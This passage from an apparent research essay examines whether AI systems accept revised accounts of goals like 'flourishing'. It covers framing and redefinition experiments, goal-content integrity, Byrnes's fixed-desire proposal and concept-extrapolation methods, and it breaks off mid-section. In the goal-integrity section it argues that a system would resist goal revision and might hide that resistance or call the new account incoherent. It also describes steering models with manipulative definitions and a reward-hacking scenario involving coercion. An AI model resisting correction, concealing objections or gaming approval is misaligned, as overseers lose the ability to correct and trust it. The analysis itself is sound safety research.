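A model that gave the same verdict to every question would pass every test of rewording. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, instead studied changes to the situation itself that are known to affect people's judgements.

They used 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule could do some good. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers changed the dilemmas in up to three ways: they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family. The effect of a change is

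shift = P(break the rule | changed version) − P(break the rule | original)

Each probability came from 60 answers, covering three ways of asking the question and both orders of the options, to average out most effects of format. Nearly all of the 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured the rule in the original dilemmas moved about as much as the others. A model's firm verdict on one version of a case is therefore weak evidence that it will give the same verdict on another.

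It is debatable whether all three changes should matter. Replacing strangers with family changes the facts, and many people think we owe more to our families. A vivid description of suffering may add little new information. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats vividness as framing that should not change a decision. Sauter and Schirmer, however, include it because it affects people, and leave open how sensitive a model should be.

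Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a changed verdict is a mistake until they have decided which differences matter. For flourishing, the designers' account determines this. If flourishing is satisfaction, giving Ana more options should affect the verdict only if it also affects how satisfied she is, but if flourishing consists in having real options, it should affect the verdict even when her satisfaction stays the same. A system that has replaced the first account with the second should start responding to her options and stop responding to her satisfaction. Checking for both changes is a more demanding test than looking for one changed verdict.

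### Comparison with people

People's choices also depend partly on how the outcomes are described, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981. To say that models are less stable than people, researchers would have to give both the same reworded questions. Elkins and Chun leave this to future work, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not ask people to judge their rewritten posts.

Sauter and Schirmer compared people with models directly, although they changed the context of the dilemmas instead of only rewording them. They gave 20 of their dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. People moved towards breaking the rule by 12.2 percentage points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 points when the description was vivid and 8.3 points when it spelled out the benefits. These shifts are about as large as those of a typical model. But most models responded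 most strongly to the benefits, which had the smallest effect on people.

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to changes as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.40 for benefits and 0.50 for vividness. OpenHermes 2.5, an older open-weight model, agreed on 35% of the originals, but its correlations were higher, at 0.52 and 0.61. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. The result still resembles goal misgeneralisation, because a model can match human verdicts on one set of cases without responding to the features that change people's judgements.

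### A remedy that changes the model's internal state

Hwang and colleagues, who were trying to make models' decisions more stable, rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas in three ways that were supposed to preserve the facts. One told the story in terms that favoured a particular value, another emphasised short-term or long-term consequences, and the third made an option more vivid. They designed all three to push the model away from the option it had originally chosen, so the results show how easily someone could sway a model deliberately. Ordinary variation in wording may have less effect.

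The tests covered three small models from 2023 and 2024. Value-laden retelling changed 36% to 47% of decisions, while plain paraphrases of the same material changed 18% to 22%. Vividness had no more effect overall than a paraphrase. Some of the decisions that changed under value-laden retelling may have changed for good reason. For example, one retelling turns a post with "harmful ideology" into a contested idea that opens a debate, which arguably describes a different post.

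Their remedy, VALIGN, first adds an instruction to step back from how the situation is presented and rely on core values. It then changes the model's *hidden state*, a list of numbers h that represents the text at one stage of processing. The researchers ask the model which values guide its decisions and extract a direction w from its hidden state at that point. They also compare hidden states for framed and unframed dilemmas to find four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which time and vividness framing have the most effect. VALIGN moves the hidden state towards the values and then removes the parts that lie along the other four directions:

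h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σᵢ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ

The constant α sets how strongly the method pushes towards w. If h* is (3, 4), for example, and the only framing direction is (1, 0), the second step removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4). The framing can then no longer affect the decision through the first number.

The share of decisions that changed under framing was:

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | Values instruction in system prompt | VALIGN |
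|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

Telling the models to be objective made them much less stable. A rate near 50% is what two unrelated coin tosses would give. Hwang and colleagues observe that such prompts also changed the models' answers to the original dilemmas. VALIGN helped all three models. It more than halved the rate for Llama, but for Qwen it did little better than a general instruction about values in the system prompt, which is much simpler to use.

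Stability could be a disadvantage when designers revise a goal, because VALIGN ties a model's decisions to the values it already reports. If the charity's system equates flourishing with satisfaction, VALIGN might make it recommend keeping Ana satisfied however the question is worded, even when the wording uses the designers' new account of flourishing. Hwang and colleagues did not test this, because they never tried to change a model's values.

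### Rewording as a control

Designers can use rewordings to test how much of a system's response to a new account comes from its wording alone. Suppose the system classes 100 people like Ana as flourishing. The designers first restate the old account in different words, and 24 verdicts change. They then give the system the new account. If 30 verdicts change, the new account has had little effect beyond that of rewording, but if 90 change, the wording is unlikely to be the main cause. The rewordings should match the new account in length, style and position in the prompt, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that moving the same instructions can change more than a fifth of verdicts.

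They would have to run this control on the system they use, because the published rates vary widely between models. The newest models Elkins and Chun tested include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Farid and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. None of the five studies includes GPT-6 Astra, which Wu and Xiao used in their work on missing definitions. Extrapolating from older models would also be risky, because Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to changes in context than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models responded more.

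The control should cover the system's advice as well as its verdicts. Elkins and Chun warn that their results concern opinions about what someone else should do, and that nobody has tested whether the same models are equally unstable when they follow instructions. A system's verdict on Ana might change with every rewording while its advice to the charity stayed the same, or the reverse.

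## Why a valid reinterpretation can be rejected as incoherent

A system can also fail by keeping a judgement it has good reason to change. If the designers tell the charity's system that flourishing means having real options, it might answer that this makes no sense, because Ana is satisfied and therefore flourishing. The designers believe they have given a better account of the system's goal, but the system treats that account as a misuse of the word "flourishing".

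One can argue that training will normally produce this response:

1. The system judges statements about a concept by its learned criterion.
2. A valid revision disagrees with that criterion on some cases.
3. By that criterion, the disagreement looks like a contradiction.
4. The system therefore rejects a valid revision.

Strawson's objection concerns whether a revision changes the subject. The prediction here is that a system could reject a revision as incoherent even if the revision doesn't change the subject. Better reasons from the designers might not help, because those reasons are also statements about flourishing, and the system would judge them by the same criterion.

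Of the four claims, the one about disagreement is the most likely to be true. Some revisions change no verdicts, but designers usually revise an account because they think it gets some cases wrong, and only those revisions matter here.

### The contradiction depends on Ana

The old criterion and the new account do not contradict each other on their own. Together they imply that the satisfied people are exactly the people with real options, which was true of everyone in training. A contradiction appears only when somebody adds a fact about Ana:

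- A person is flourishing if and only if she is satisfied.
- A person is flourishing if and only if she has real options.
- Ana is satisfied and has few real options.

These statements cannot all be true, but logic does not determine which one to give up. If the system gives up the old criterion, its goal carries over to the new account. If it gives up the new account, it rejects the revision. It could also deny the fact about Ana and claim that she has real options, as happens when a system applies its old criterion while using the new words.

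The argument therefore works only if the old criterion is the one thing the system will not give up. This would be true if the system treated satisfaction as the *definition* of flourishing, in the way that being unmarried is part of the definition of "bachelor". The system would then reject flourishing without satisfaction as incoherent, like a married bachelor, and would not treat it as a discovery.

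One reply is that a criterion can be evidence about a concept without defining it. A doctor who diagnoses infections from fevers can still learn that a patient has one without the other. Similarly, a system might have learned that satisfaction is a reliable sign of flourishing and still accept that the two are different.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the system is unsure which of the four rules that fit its training is the right account of flourishing. It gives 85% to S (satisfaction) and 5% each to C (real options), "S and C" and "S or C". It expects its designers to announce the right rule 91% of the time and each wrong rule 3% of the time. They announce C. By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that announcement if the rule were right, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

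| Rule | Before | Chance of announcing C if this rule is right | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 85% | 3% | 34% |
| C | 5% | 91% | 61% |
| S and C | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| S or C | 5% | 3% | 2% |

A system that treats S as a definition in effect starts with 100% probability on S. Nothing anybody said could change that, because the alternatives start at zero and multiplying zero by any number gives zero. A system that started with 99.7% on S and 0.1% on each alternative would also barely move, reaching about 3% for C. It would judge the designers to be wrong, but it could still understand them, and enough further evidence would change that judgement.

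So a system that keeps some doubt about its criterion can't validly infer that a reinterpretation is contradictory just because it disagrees with that criterion. Trained systems may or may not keep such doubt. The CoinRun agent has no view about coins to doubt. A language model's training data includes arguments about what flourishing is, so the model can at least describe satisfaction as one view among several. It might still apply a satisfaction test whenever it has to decide a case, and experiments with redefined words give some evidence about whether it does.

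### Redefining π

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 public contest, offered money for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. One winner, Redefine, consists of 1,244 questions that give a familiar symbol or expression a new meaning. A prompt might redefine π as 462, or define "5+15" as a string of text and ask for its first digit, which is then 5 instead of 2. People who checked a sample of the questions agreed with every intended answer.

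McKenzie and colleagues attribute the models' errors to a *strong prior*. A language model has information from both its training text and the prompt, and a redefinition puts the two in conflict. Larger models seemed to rely more on what they had learned in training. This is close to the claim that a system judges by its learned criterion, but it adds the worrying point that more capable systems do so more.

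Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Accuracy on Redefine had no significant relationship with model size, amount of training or the combination of the two. The two largest models appeared to get worse with more training, but a pattern in two models is weak evidence.

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on questions that redefined 15 constants and 16 units of measure. Some questions set π to 4.5, 500, −10 or the value of another constant, and others defined a minute as 100 seconds. The easiest questions asked for a constant's first digit, and the hardest took several steps, such as working out the Earth's surface area. An answer counted as *anchored* if the model had been right before the redefinition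 and was wrong afterwards, for example because it still gave 3 as the first digit of π.

The largest models in a family often anchored most on the hardest questions. When each constant took the value of a very different one, the rates for three Llama models were:

| Parameters | Anchored, free answer | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 70 billion | 33% | 73% |
| 405 billion | 53% | 93% |

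Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models reason less flexibly, but the scoring explains at least part of the trend. A model that cannot solve the original problem cannot give an anchored answer to the changed one, so weak models have fewer chances to anchor. Models that did better before the redefinition tended to anchor more on the hardest questions, where weak models fail most often, but on easier questions the relationship was weak or reversed. Each percentage in the table is also based on only 15 questions.

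It is also debatable whether all the anchored answers are wrong. Redefining a symbol does not change the Earth's size, so a person told that "π" now means 500 could fairly give the Earth's real surface area, reasoning that the usual formula was written with the old π. If π is redefined as −10, following the instruction gives a negative surface area. Some models may have used the old value by default and others because it gives the correct area, and the scores do not distinguish them.

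Results from newer models make the strong-prior explanation look much less general. Wu and Xiao withheld definitions in their main experiments, but they also ran the original 1,244 Redefine questions with the new meanings stated. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinitions, both GPT models went back to the usual meaning on about 98% of the questions. These two models have a very strong default towards the usual meaning but can override it almost completely when given a new one. The questions have been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data, and the DeepSeek result shows that the ability is not universal.

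A word's old meaning can still affect a model that chooses the right answer. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), which tests redefined words in translations from Mandarin to English, cites Wang's finding that familiar associations still influenced the probabilities of a model's possible answers after a redefinition. An influence too weak to change the answer to an easy question might still change it when two answers are almost equally likely.

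### Redefining toxicity

These tasks are a poor substitute for a value such as flourishing, because nobody has a stake in what π equals. Toxicity is a closer substitute. Some organisations that moderate online discussion use the word for attacks on protected groups, while others include any behaviour that disrupts a game. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) examines how nine language models respond when a prompt supplies one of these definitions.

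The researchers first asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to the definition behind each of six collections of messages. Models whose explanation was closer to a collection's definition tended to label its messages more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and collection, after allowing for differences between the collections. The correlation was 0.53 when the prompt supplied the definition and four labelled examples, which suggests that a stated definition does not simply replace a model's own concept. The evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and a better model might both explain toxicity in a more standard way and label it more accurately.

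Errors were hard to correct. The researchers took the messages that a model had mislabelled when the prompt gave only the task's name, then added the right definition, examples or both, or used software to improve the prompt. These changes corrected 34.8% of the errors overall, 51.8% of those made with 60% to 70% confidence, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. In another test, a three-round conversation that added examples, the definition and an explicit request to reconsider corrected 18.7% of errors, and only 8.5% of the high-confidence ones.

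Yet the definitions did affect the models' labels. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from the wrong collection, the labels shifted in the direction it implied. Definitions that required an attack on somebody's identity led models to under-report toxicity by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the broadest definitions led them to over-report it by 9 to 13. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so one could not tell from a model's confidence that it had the wrong definition.

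Both results fit the idea that a model's verdict is a compromise between its own concept and the one it was given. The argument makes a stronger claim, that the learned criterion settles every case. Some of the persistent errors may also not be errors. The study scored models against human labels, and one borrowed definition matched those labels slightly better than the collections' own definitions did (82.6% against 82.0%). A model could therefore apply the stated definition correctly and be marked wrong because the labellers had not.

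The experiment also could not have detected a model rejecting the definition as absurd, because each model had to answer "toxic" or "not toxic" and give a number for its confidence. All nine models are older than the GPT models in Wu and Xiao's study, and nobody seems to have repeated the toxicity test on that newer generation.

### A single sentence can undo a redefinition

Even after a model has adopted a new meaning, it may not keep it for long. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, the study in which "letter" came to mean "mouse", went on to insert one more sentence between the instruction and the test. The sentence came with no comment. Its effect depended on how it used the words:

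| Instruction | Next sentence | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The model went back to "mouse" |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weaker |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |

In the last row, the sentence suggests the opposite of the instruction, and the model behaved much as if it had received the opposite instruction. The sentences had little effect without a redefinition before them. For example, "The letter eats crumbs" alone did not teach the model that letters are mice. The researchers averaged these results over 870 ordered pairs of words but used only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is small by current standards.

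The second row is the most worrying for designers because the sentence is so ordinary. The charity's system might read the new account of flourishing and then a case file in which a social worker remarks that Ana is flourishing because she seems so content. If the result carries over from invented word swaps to concepts, which nobody has tested, that remark could bring back the old criterion even though no one had argued for it and the system had not rejected anything.

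### Inability, refusal and disagreement

A system that keeps giving the old verdict may be unable to apply the new account, or it may have the ability but not use it. The published scores mostly don't distinguish these cases. Stringli and colleagues counted blank answers, nonsense and outright refusals to perform the redefinition as one category. Casanova and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions, and say they cannot separate limits of ability from deliberate safety restrictions. For example, a model trained to be strict about abusive messages might stay strict under a laxer definition, even if it is able to apply that definition.

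Designers could separate the possibilities by defining a new word, "optioned", as having real options and asking which of a hundred people are optioned. A system that gets this wrong cannot apply the account. If it succeeds with "optioned" but drifts back to satisfaction when the word is "flourishing", the familiar word is interfering. If it can also work out what would follow if the new account of flourishing were true, but still calls the account contradictory or off the subject, it is rejecting the account. Calling the account coherent but false is a milder response, since the designers can ask for the system's reasons and answer them.

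The redefinition experiments only stipulated new meanings, so none of them tested whether a model would accept a revision. Someone who agrees to use π to mean 462 doesn't have to believe anything new about circles. Suppose the system said last week that Ana was flourishing. If the new definition of "flourishing" is a stipulation, that verdict was correct in last week's sense and doesn't have to be withdrawn, but if the definition is a revision, the verdict was a mistake.

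So the designers could ask the system about its old verdict that Ana was flourishing. If it replies that she was flourishing "in the sense we used then", it has followed a stipulation. If it withdraws the verdict, gives a reason and later applies the new account to an email that doesn't mention that account, it has done much more than follow a stipulation. But a system might withdraw any verdict on request, so the designers still need to test it with a deliberately bad account, such as the one about boats, as a control.

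The GPT models' near-perfect scores therefore count against only the version of the argument in which a strong learned meaning must make a contrary statement unintelligible to a model. They do not show whether the same model would accept the contrary statement as true, or whether its goal would change if it did.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

A system could find the new account coherent, even correct, and still resist it. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most goal-directed systems would try to protect their goals from change. His example is an agent that loves books, whose goals an arsonist could alter so that it enjoys burning books. The agent judges this future by its current goals and sees a disaster, even though its future self would be delighted. Nick Bostrom named this idea *goal-content integrity* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

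In symbols, let U be the agent's present goal and U′ the proposed one. The agent compares

E[U | it keeps U] with E[U | it adopts U′]

where E is the expected value. U appears on both sides, and U′ matters only as a prediction of how the agent would behave. If the agent would be equally capable either way, the left side can't be smaller, since a future self that pursues U will do at least as well by U as one that pursues something else.

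The charity's earlier choice was between a programme that keeps Ana satisfied and one that widens her options but leaves her less satisfied. If the system's goal is her satisfaction, it scores 1 by keeping that goal and choosing the first programme, and 0 by adopting the options account and choosing the second. The system should therefore resist the new account. Sen's arguments about contented poverty are irrelevant here because the system's goal doesn't depend on what flourishing is.

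This is a separate way to reach the same conclusion, and it doesn't require a contradiction. It also gives a capable system a motive to hide its resistance, or to call the account incoherent when its real objection is that the account would change its behaviour.

Both writers allow exceptions. Bostrom mentions agents with preferences about their own goals, such as wanting to become an agent that holds certain values. The argument also assumes a system that plans ahead, has a reasonably definite goal and realises that the restatement might change that goal. A language model that answers one question at a time may not fit that description, though an agent that runs a charity's programmes for months might come closer.

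### Valuing satisfaction, or valuing whatever flourishing is

The calculation for Ana assumed that the system values satisfaction itself. The system could instead value flourishing, whatever that turns out to be, and pursue satisfaction only as its current best estimate of flourishing. These two kinds of system behave identically until someone gives them a reason to think flourishing is something else.

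The earlier probabilities show the difference. A system that values whatever flourishing is can score each programme by the probability that it would leave Ana flourishing:

| System | Keep Ana satisfied | Widen her options |
|---|---|---|
| Values satisfaction itself, before or after the announcement | 1 | 0 |
| Values whatever flourishing is, before | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Values whatever flourishing is, after | 0.36 | 0.64 |

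A system that values satisfaction itself would choose the first programme even if it were certain that the designers had the right account of flourishing, because the announcement would only have taught it about the meaning of a word. For the other system, the announcement is useful information about how to achieve its existing goal, so by Omohundro's argument it has a reason to take it into account. The announcement changes that system's beliefs about what its goal requires, but not the goal itself.

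The system would still resist some changes. An edit that made it pursue real options permanently, whatever it learned later, would be a loss by its own standards, because later evidence might favour "S and C". The designers should probably welcome that resistance, given the doubts about Ben, who has plenty of options and may be depressed.

Producing such a system is the hard part. Training on people like those in the original examples is not enough, because both systems give the same answers about those people. It's also unclear what would make "whatever flourishing turns out to be" refer to the right thing. A system might instead learn to value whatever its designers *call* flourishing. It would then accept every restatement, including the one about boats, and influencing what the designers said would advance its goal.

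### The case for resisting

People other than the designers can also offer new accounts of flourishing, so a system that readily accepts reinterpretations is vulnerable to anyone with a plausible one. Suppose someone writes to the charity's system that flourishing is self-reliance, so the kindest thing the charity can do for Ana is to stop helping her. The claim has respectable precedents in philosophy and may agree with the old account on most clear cases. The writer can also support it with an argument that resembles Sen's, that a person can be satisfied yet dependent.

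The toxicity experiment contains a small version of this problem. Mistral Small, the model whose errors were easiest to correct, was also easy to mislead. Given a definition of hate speech from another collection, it corrected 73.7% of its initial errors but changed 21.0% of its correct labels to wrong ones. Casanova and colleagues conclude that if definitions can easily steer a model, it will follow harmful ones as well as helpful ones.

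A system that treats its criterion as evidence has some protection against manipulation, because it can also consider the source of a message. In the earlier calculation, a trusted announcement raised the probability of C from 5% to 61%. If there is an even chance that the message comes from a manipulator who would announce C whether or not it was true, the same announcement raises the probability only to about 9%, and keeping Ana satisfied still scores 0.86 against 0.14. The system discounts the message because it would probably have received it even if C were false, not because it judges the new account incoherent.

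Verifying an argument's source does not establish whether the argument is right, because designers can be mistaken and anyone can offer reasons worth hearing. If a stranger points out that Ana stopped wanting an education only after years of being refused one, the charity can check whether that is true without trusting the stranger. A sensible policy might let arguments from any source change what the system discusses and reports, but require approval from the people responsible for the system before an argument changes what it does. This would delay good revisions as well as bad ones, but the delay seems worth it for a charity deciding whether to withdraw support from people like Ana.

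### Fixed desires and updated ones

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a version of this dilemma that arises in training. He considers a type of AI, not yet built, that would learn somewhat as he thinks the brain does, with one learning process for beliefs about the world and another for desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs, while finding a new hobby unexpectedly pleasant changes what they want. A reward function would shape the AI's desires, as pleasure, pain and social instincts do in people.

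If the desires keep updating, they fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If the reward depends partly on people's approval, for example, the system may learn to kidnap their families to force them to approve. Designers could therefore stop some or all of the updates once the system wants roughly the right thing. They might find its concept of human flourishing, mark it as highly desirable and prevent that desirability from changing.

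But the belief process has to keep running, or the system could not learn what it needs for its work. Byrnes thinks of a concept as a bundle of associations that shifts as a system learns, so a fixed desire for flourishing would be attached to a changing concept. Eventually the system would consider an action that fits some of those associations very well and others badly. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would think it over and see how they felt, but Byrnes doesn't know what the AI would do. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option, or build new concepts that it doesn't care about at all.

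In that last case, the system would understand the designers' new account, and might even prefer it as a description, but would have no desire to act on it. This differs from both rejecting and accepting the account.

Byrnes also warns that people overestimate how well "flourishing" extends to new cases. When a person asks whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they are partly asking whether it seems good to them, and they consult their own reactions. The concept seems to handle every case because the person is using their whole moral sense to judge each one. An AI without those reactions would have only the concept's associations to go on.

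Some readers objected that current language models already judge unfamiliar moral cases rather well. Byrnes replied that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases are more familiar than they look. He thinks today's language models are basically fine because they learn mostly by imitating people, but he expects later systems to depend less on imitation. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test now, because any strange case a researcher can describe may resemble something people have already written about.

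He offers no solution, but he thinks there are options between updating every desire and updating none. Human compassion may be an example of selective updating. On his account, people learn it mainly from others who are physically present and do not unlearn it when those people are out of sight, so they still care about absent friends. A similar mechanism for flourishing might let a system revise its goal after careful discussion with its designers but not after an argument in an email. The designers would still have to specify which discussions count, and a mistake there would bring back the original problem.

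Byrnes thinks that systems defend their desires by very strong default, but not always. For example, people distrust brainwashing, but many are glad that their values changed as they grew older. A cynic could say that they are judging the change by the values it gave them.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants them to have and addresses both sides of this problem. It generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean, and leaves open whether that is an objective truth, something on which human traditions might converge, or something messier. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open empirical ones.

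This aims to get a model to value whatever goodness turns out to be. A model that had that value would treat its current criterion for flourishing as an estimate, and would have no reason to call a new account contradictory just because it changed the verdict on Ana.

The same document says Claude should resist attempts to destabilise its values through manipulation, role-play, persistent pressure or appeals to a different "true self". It sets a few absolute limits that Claude should keep even when it cannot immediately answer an argument for crossing them. More generally, if moral reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems.

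These passages are compatible because the constitution separates inquiry from conduct. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it thinks about ethics, but it should keep a strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. It should also not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it, so that a revision remains possible even if Claude disagrees with it. The shared values the document lists are basic, such as opposition to murder, lying and exploitation. The options account of flourishing conflicts with none of them, so it should not set off the alarm, but the self-reliance account might if it meant abandoning Ana.

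Valid revisions are difficult to handle when they conflict with what most people believe at the time. When most people accepted slavery, a rule of deferring to shared values would have counted against the view that it was wrong. There is more reason for confidence in the values the constitution lists because they are so widely shared now, but a model that followed the rule might still treat a correct future revision as faulty reasoning. The constitution also describes what Anthropic wants, which may differ from what a model trained on it has learned.

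## Training methods meant to make objectives carry over

Anthropic's constitution describes the values a model should have, but training has to produce them. Researchers have tried keeping several possible goals open, choosing training situations that expose a wrong goal, and teaching a model the reasons behind the behaviour they want. They tested these methods on new situations, not revised concepts, so it is partly guesswork how much the methods would help with a restated goal.

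### Keeping several goals open

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and Gorman worked, set out to turn concept extrapolation into an algorithm. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* describes a plan for a system that would keep every extension of its reward data consistent with training, then pick a safe one. The company's first test case was the *lion and husky problem*. An image classifier learns from pictures in which the lions are always in the desert and the huskies always in the snow, so the labels fit a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds equally well. A good algorithm would find both classifiers without anyone labelling sand or snow. The system could then act cautiously or ask a person which one the designers meant.

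Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a method for finding such classifiers. Their example has cows on grass and camels on sand. The method works as follows:

1. Build a neural network with one shared body and several outputs, called heads. Each head is a separate classifier.
2. Train every head to label the cows and camels correctly.
3. Also show the heads unlabelled pictures from the new setting, which include cows on sand, and push their predictions there towards statistical independence.
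4. Ask a person to label the few pictures on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The third step uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. For heads i and j with predictions ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ, it is

I(i, j) = D( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the predictions are independent. Lee and colleagues could have rewarded disagreement instead, but a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer disagrees completely while relying on the same feature. A further term in training can stop a head from giving every new picture the same label.

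One test of the method used pictures of birds in which every waterbird in training had water behind it and every landbird had land. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls this a *complete spurious correlation*, because the wrong rule agrees with the right one on every training example. Two heads trained with the method scored 82.4% on the combination of bird and background they handled worst, while two ordinary classifiers trained separately scored 34.8% on theirs. Separate training did not help because both classifiers tended to learn whatever was easiest. With only four labelled pictures from the new setting, the method also beat two others that used 128.

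On a collection of celebrity photographs with a weaker correlation, the method scored 55.0%, while a competing method scored 81.1%. However, the competing method needed extra labels to choose its settings, and its score fell to 40.6% without them.

### Which question would separate the four rules?

In the constructed example, four rules fit the training data: S (satisfied), C (has real options), "S and C", and "S or C". Suppose a two-headed network learns from the same people, and that its unlabelled data contain equal numbers of all four types of person, including people like Ana and Ben. The mutual information between each pair of rules is then:

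| Pair of rules | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| S and C, as separate rules | 0 |
| "S and C" with "S or C" | 0.12 |
| Either single feature with either combined rule | 0.31 |

The method therefore favours one head that tests for satisfaction and one that tests for options. Asking a person whether Ana is flourishing is enough to choose between them, since a yes selects S and a no selects C. Asking about Ben would work equally well.

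If all four rules were candidates, the system would have to ask the designers about both people. Asking about both is also useful when there are only two heads, because the right rule might not be among them. Suppose the designers believe that flourishing requires both satisfaction and options, and so would say that neither Ana nor Ben is flourishing. If the system asks only about Ana, it selects C and then wrongly classes Ben as flourishing. If it asks about both, each head gets one answer right and one wrong. The designers can then see that their list of candidates is incomplete, but only if they check the scores, since the published procedure returns the head with the highest score.

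More heads would help. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a simple problem with points on a plane, together the heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the data. But extra heads can't learn a distinction that is absent from the data. Armstrong explains this to Filan with pictures of one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Which features are worth separating depends on the unlabelled pictures. If these include a zero above a one, it is worth separating the top digit from the bottom digit, but if they mix halves of digits, it is worth separating other features.

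If satisfaction and fulfilled desires always occur together in the unlabelled data, nothing would lead the system to treat them as separate candidates. A new account of flourishing that depends on a distinction nobody had drawn before is likely to be missing from the candidates for the same reason. A distinction that does appear in the data may still be too rare for the method to detect. If people like Ana and people like Ben each make up 5% of the unlabelled data, S and C agree on 90% of cases and have a mutual information of 0.53 bits. The method would penalise the right pair of rules for agreeing so often, and might push the heads towards some irrelevant difference.

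### The CoinRun result

Aligned AI applied its algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), to the game in which agents learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. *CoinRun* reports that the agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. ACE compared what the agent had seen there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

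A cautious version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In the other version, a person looked at two pictures, each showing a situation that scored highly on one candidate, and chose the right one. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The results on 50,000 further levels were:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
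| Baseline that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% |

One answer from a person improved the agent considerably, and the researchers also saw it turn back for a coin that the standard agent ignored. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is an overstatement, since the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Unlike the standard agent, that agent had also practised in the new levels, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. Other researchers can't easily check this because the algorithm is proprietary.

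Caution works in this game because an agent can pick up the coin on its way to the end, but it works less well when two accounts of flourishing recommend opposite things for Ana. Asking about Ana is also harder because the system has to describe her, whereas a picture of a character touching a coin needs no explanation. Models' own judgments about a moral case can depend heavily on how someone describes it.

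The person's answer also only chooses between readings that the system already has. It settles what the designers meant all along, and the researchers never tried changing it later. Revision could be easy if the system kept the candidates it rejected. Suppose the first judges say Ana is flourishing, so the system selects S. If it still has the C head when the designers change their minds, a new label for Ana is enough to switch. Lee and colleagues' procedure returns only the selected head, so designers who expect to revise a concept have a reason to keep the rejected ones too.

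### Training where the agent does worst

Varying the coin's position in a small share of the training levels also fixed the CoinRun agent, but the designers had to know what to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to find useful training situations automatically.

Their example is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well in training as "go to the cheese". Let V(π; θ) be the reward that a policy π can expect in maze θ, counting later rewards for less. The policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best policy for that maze:

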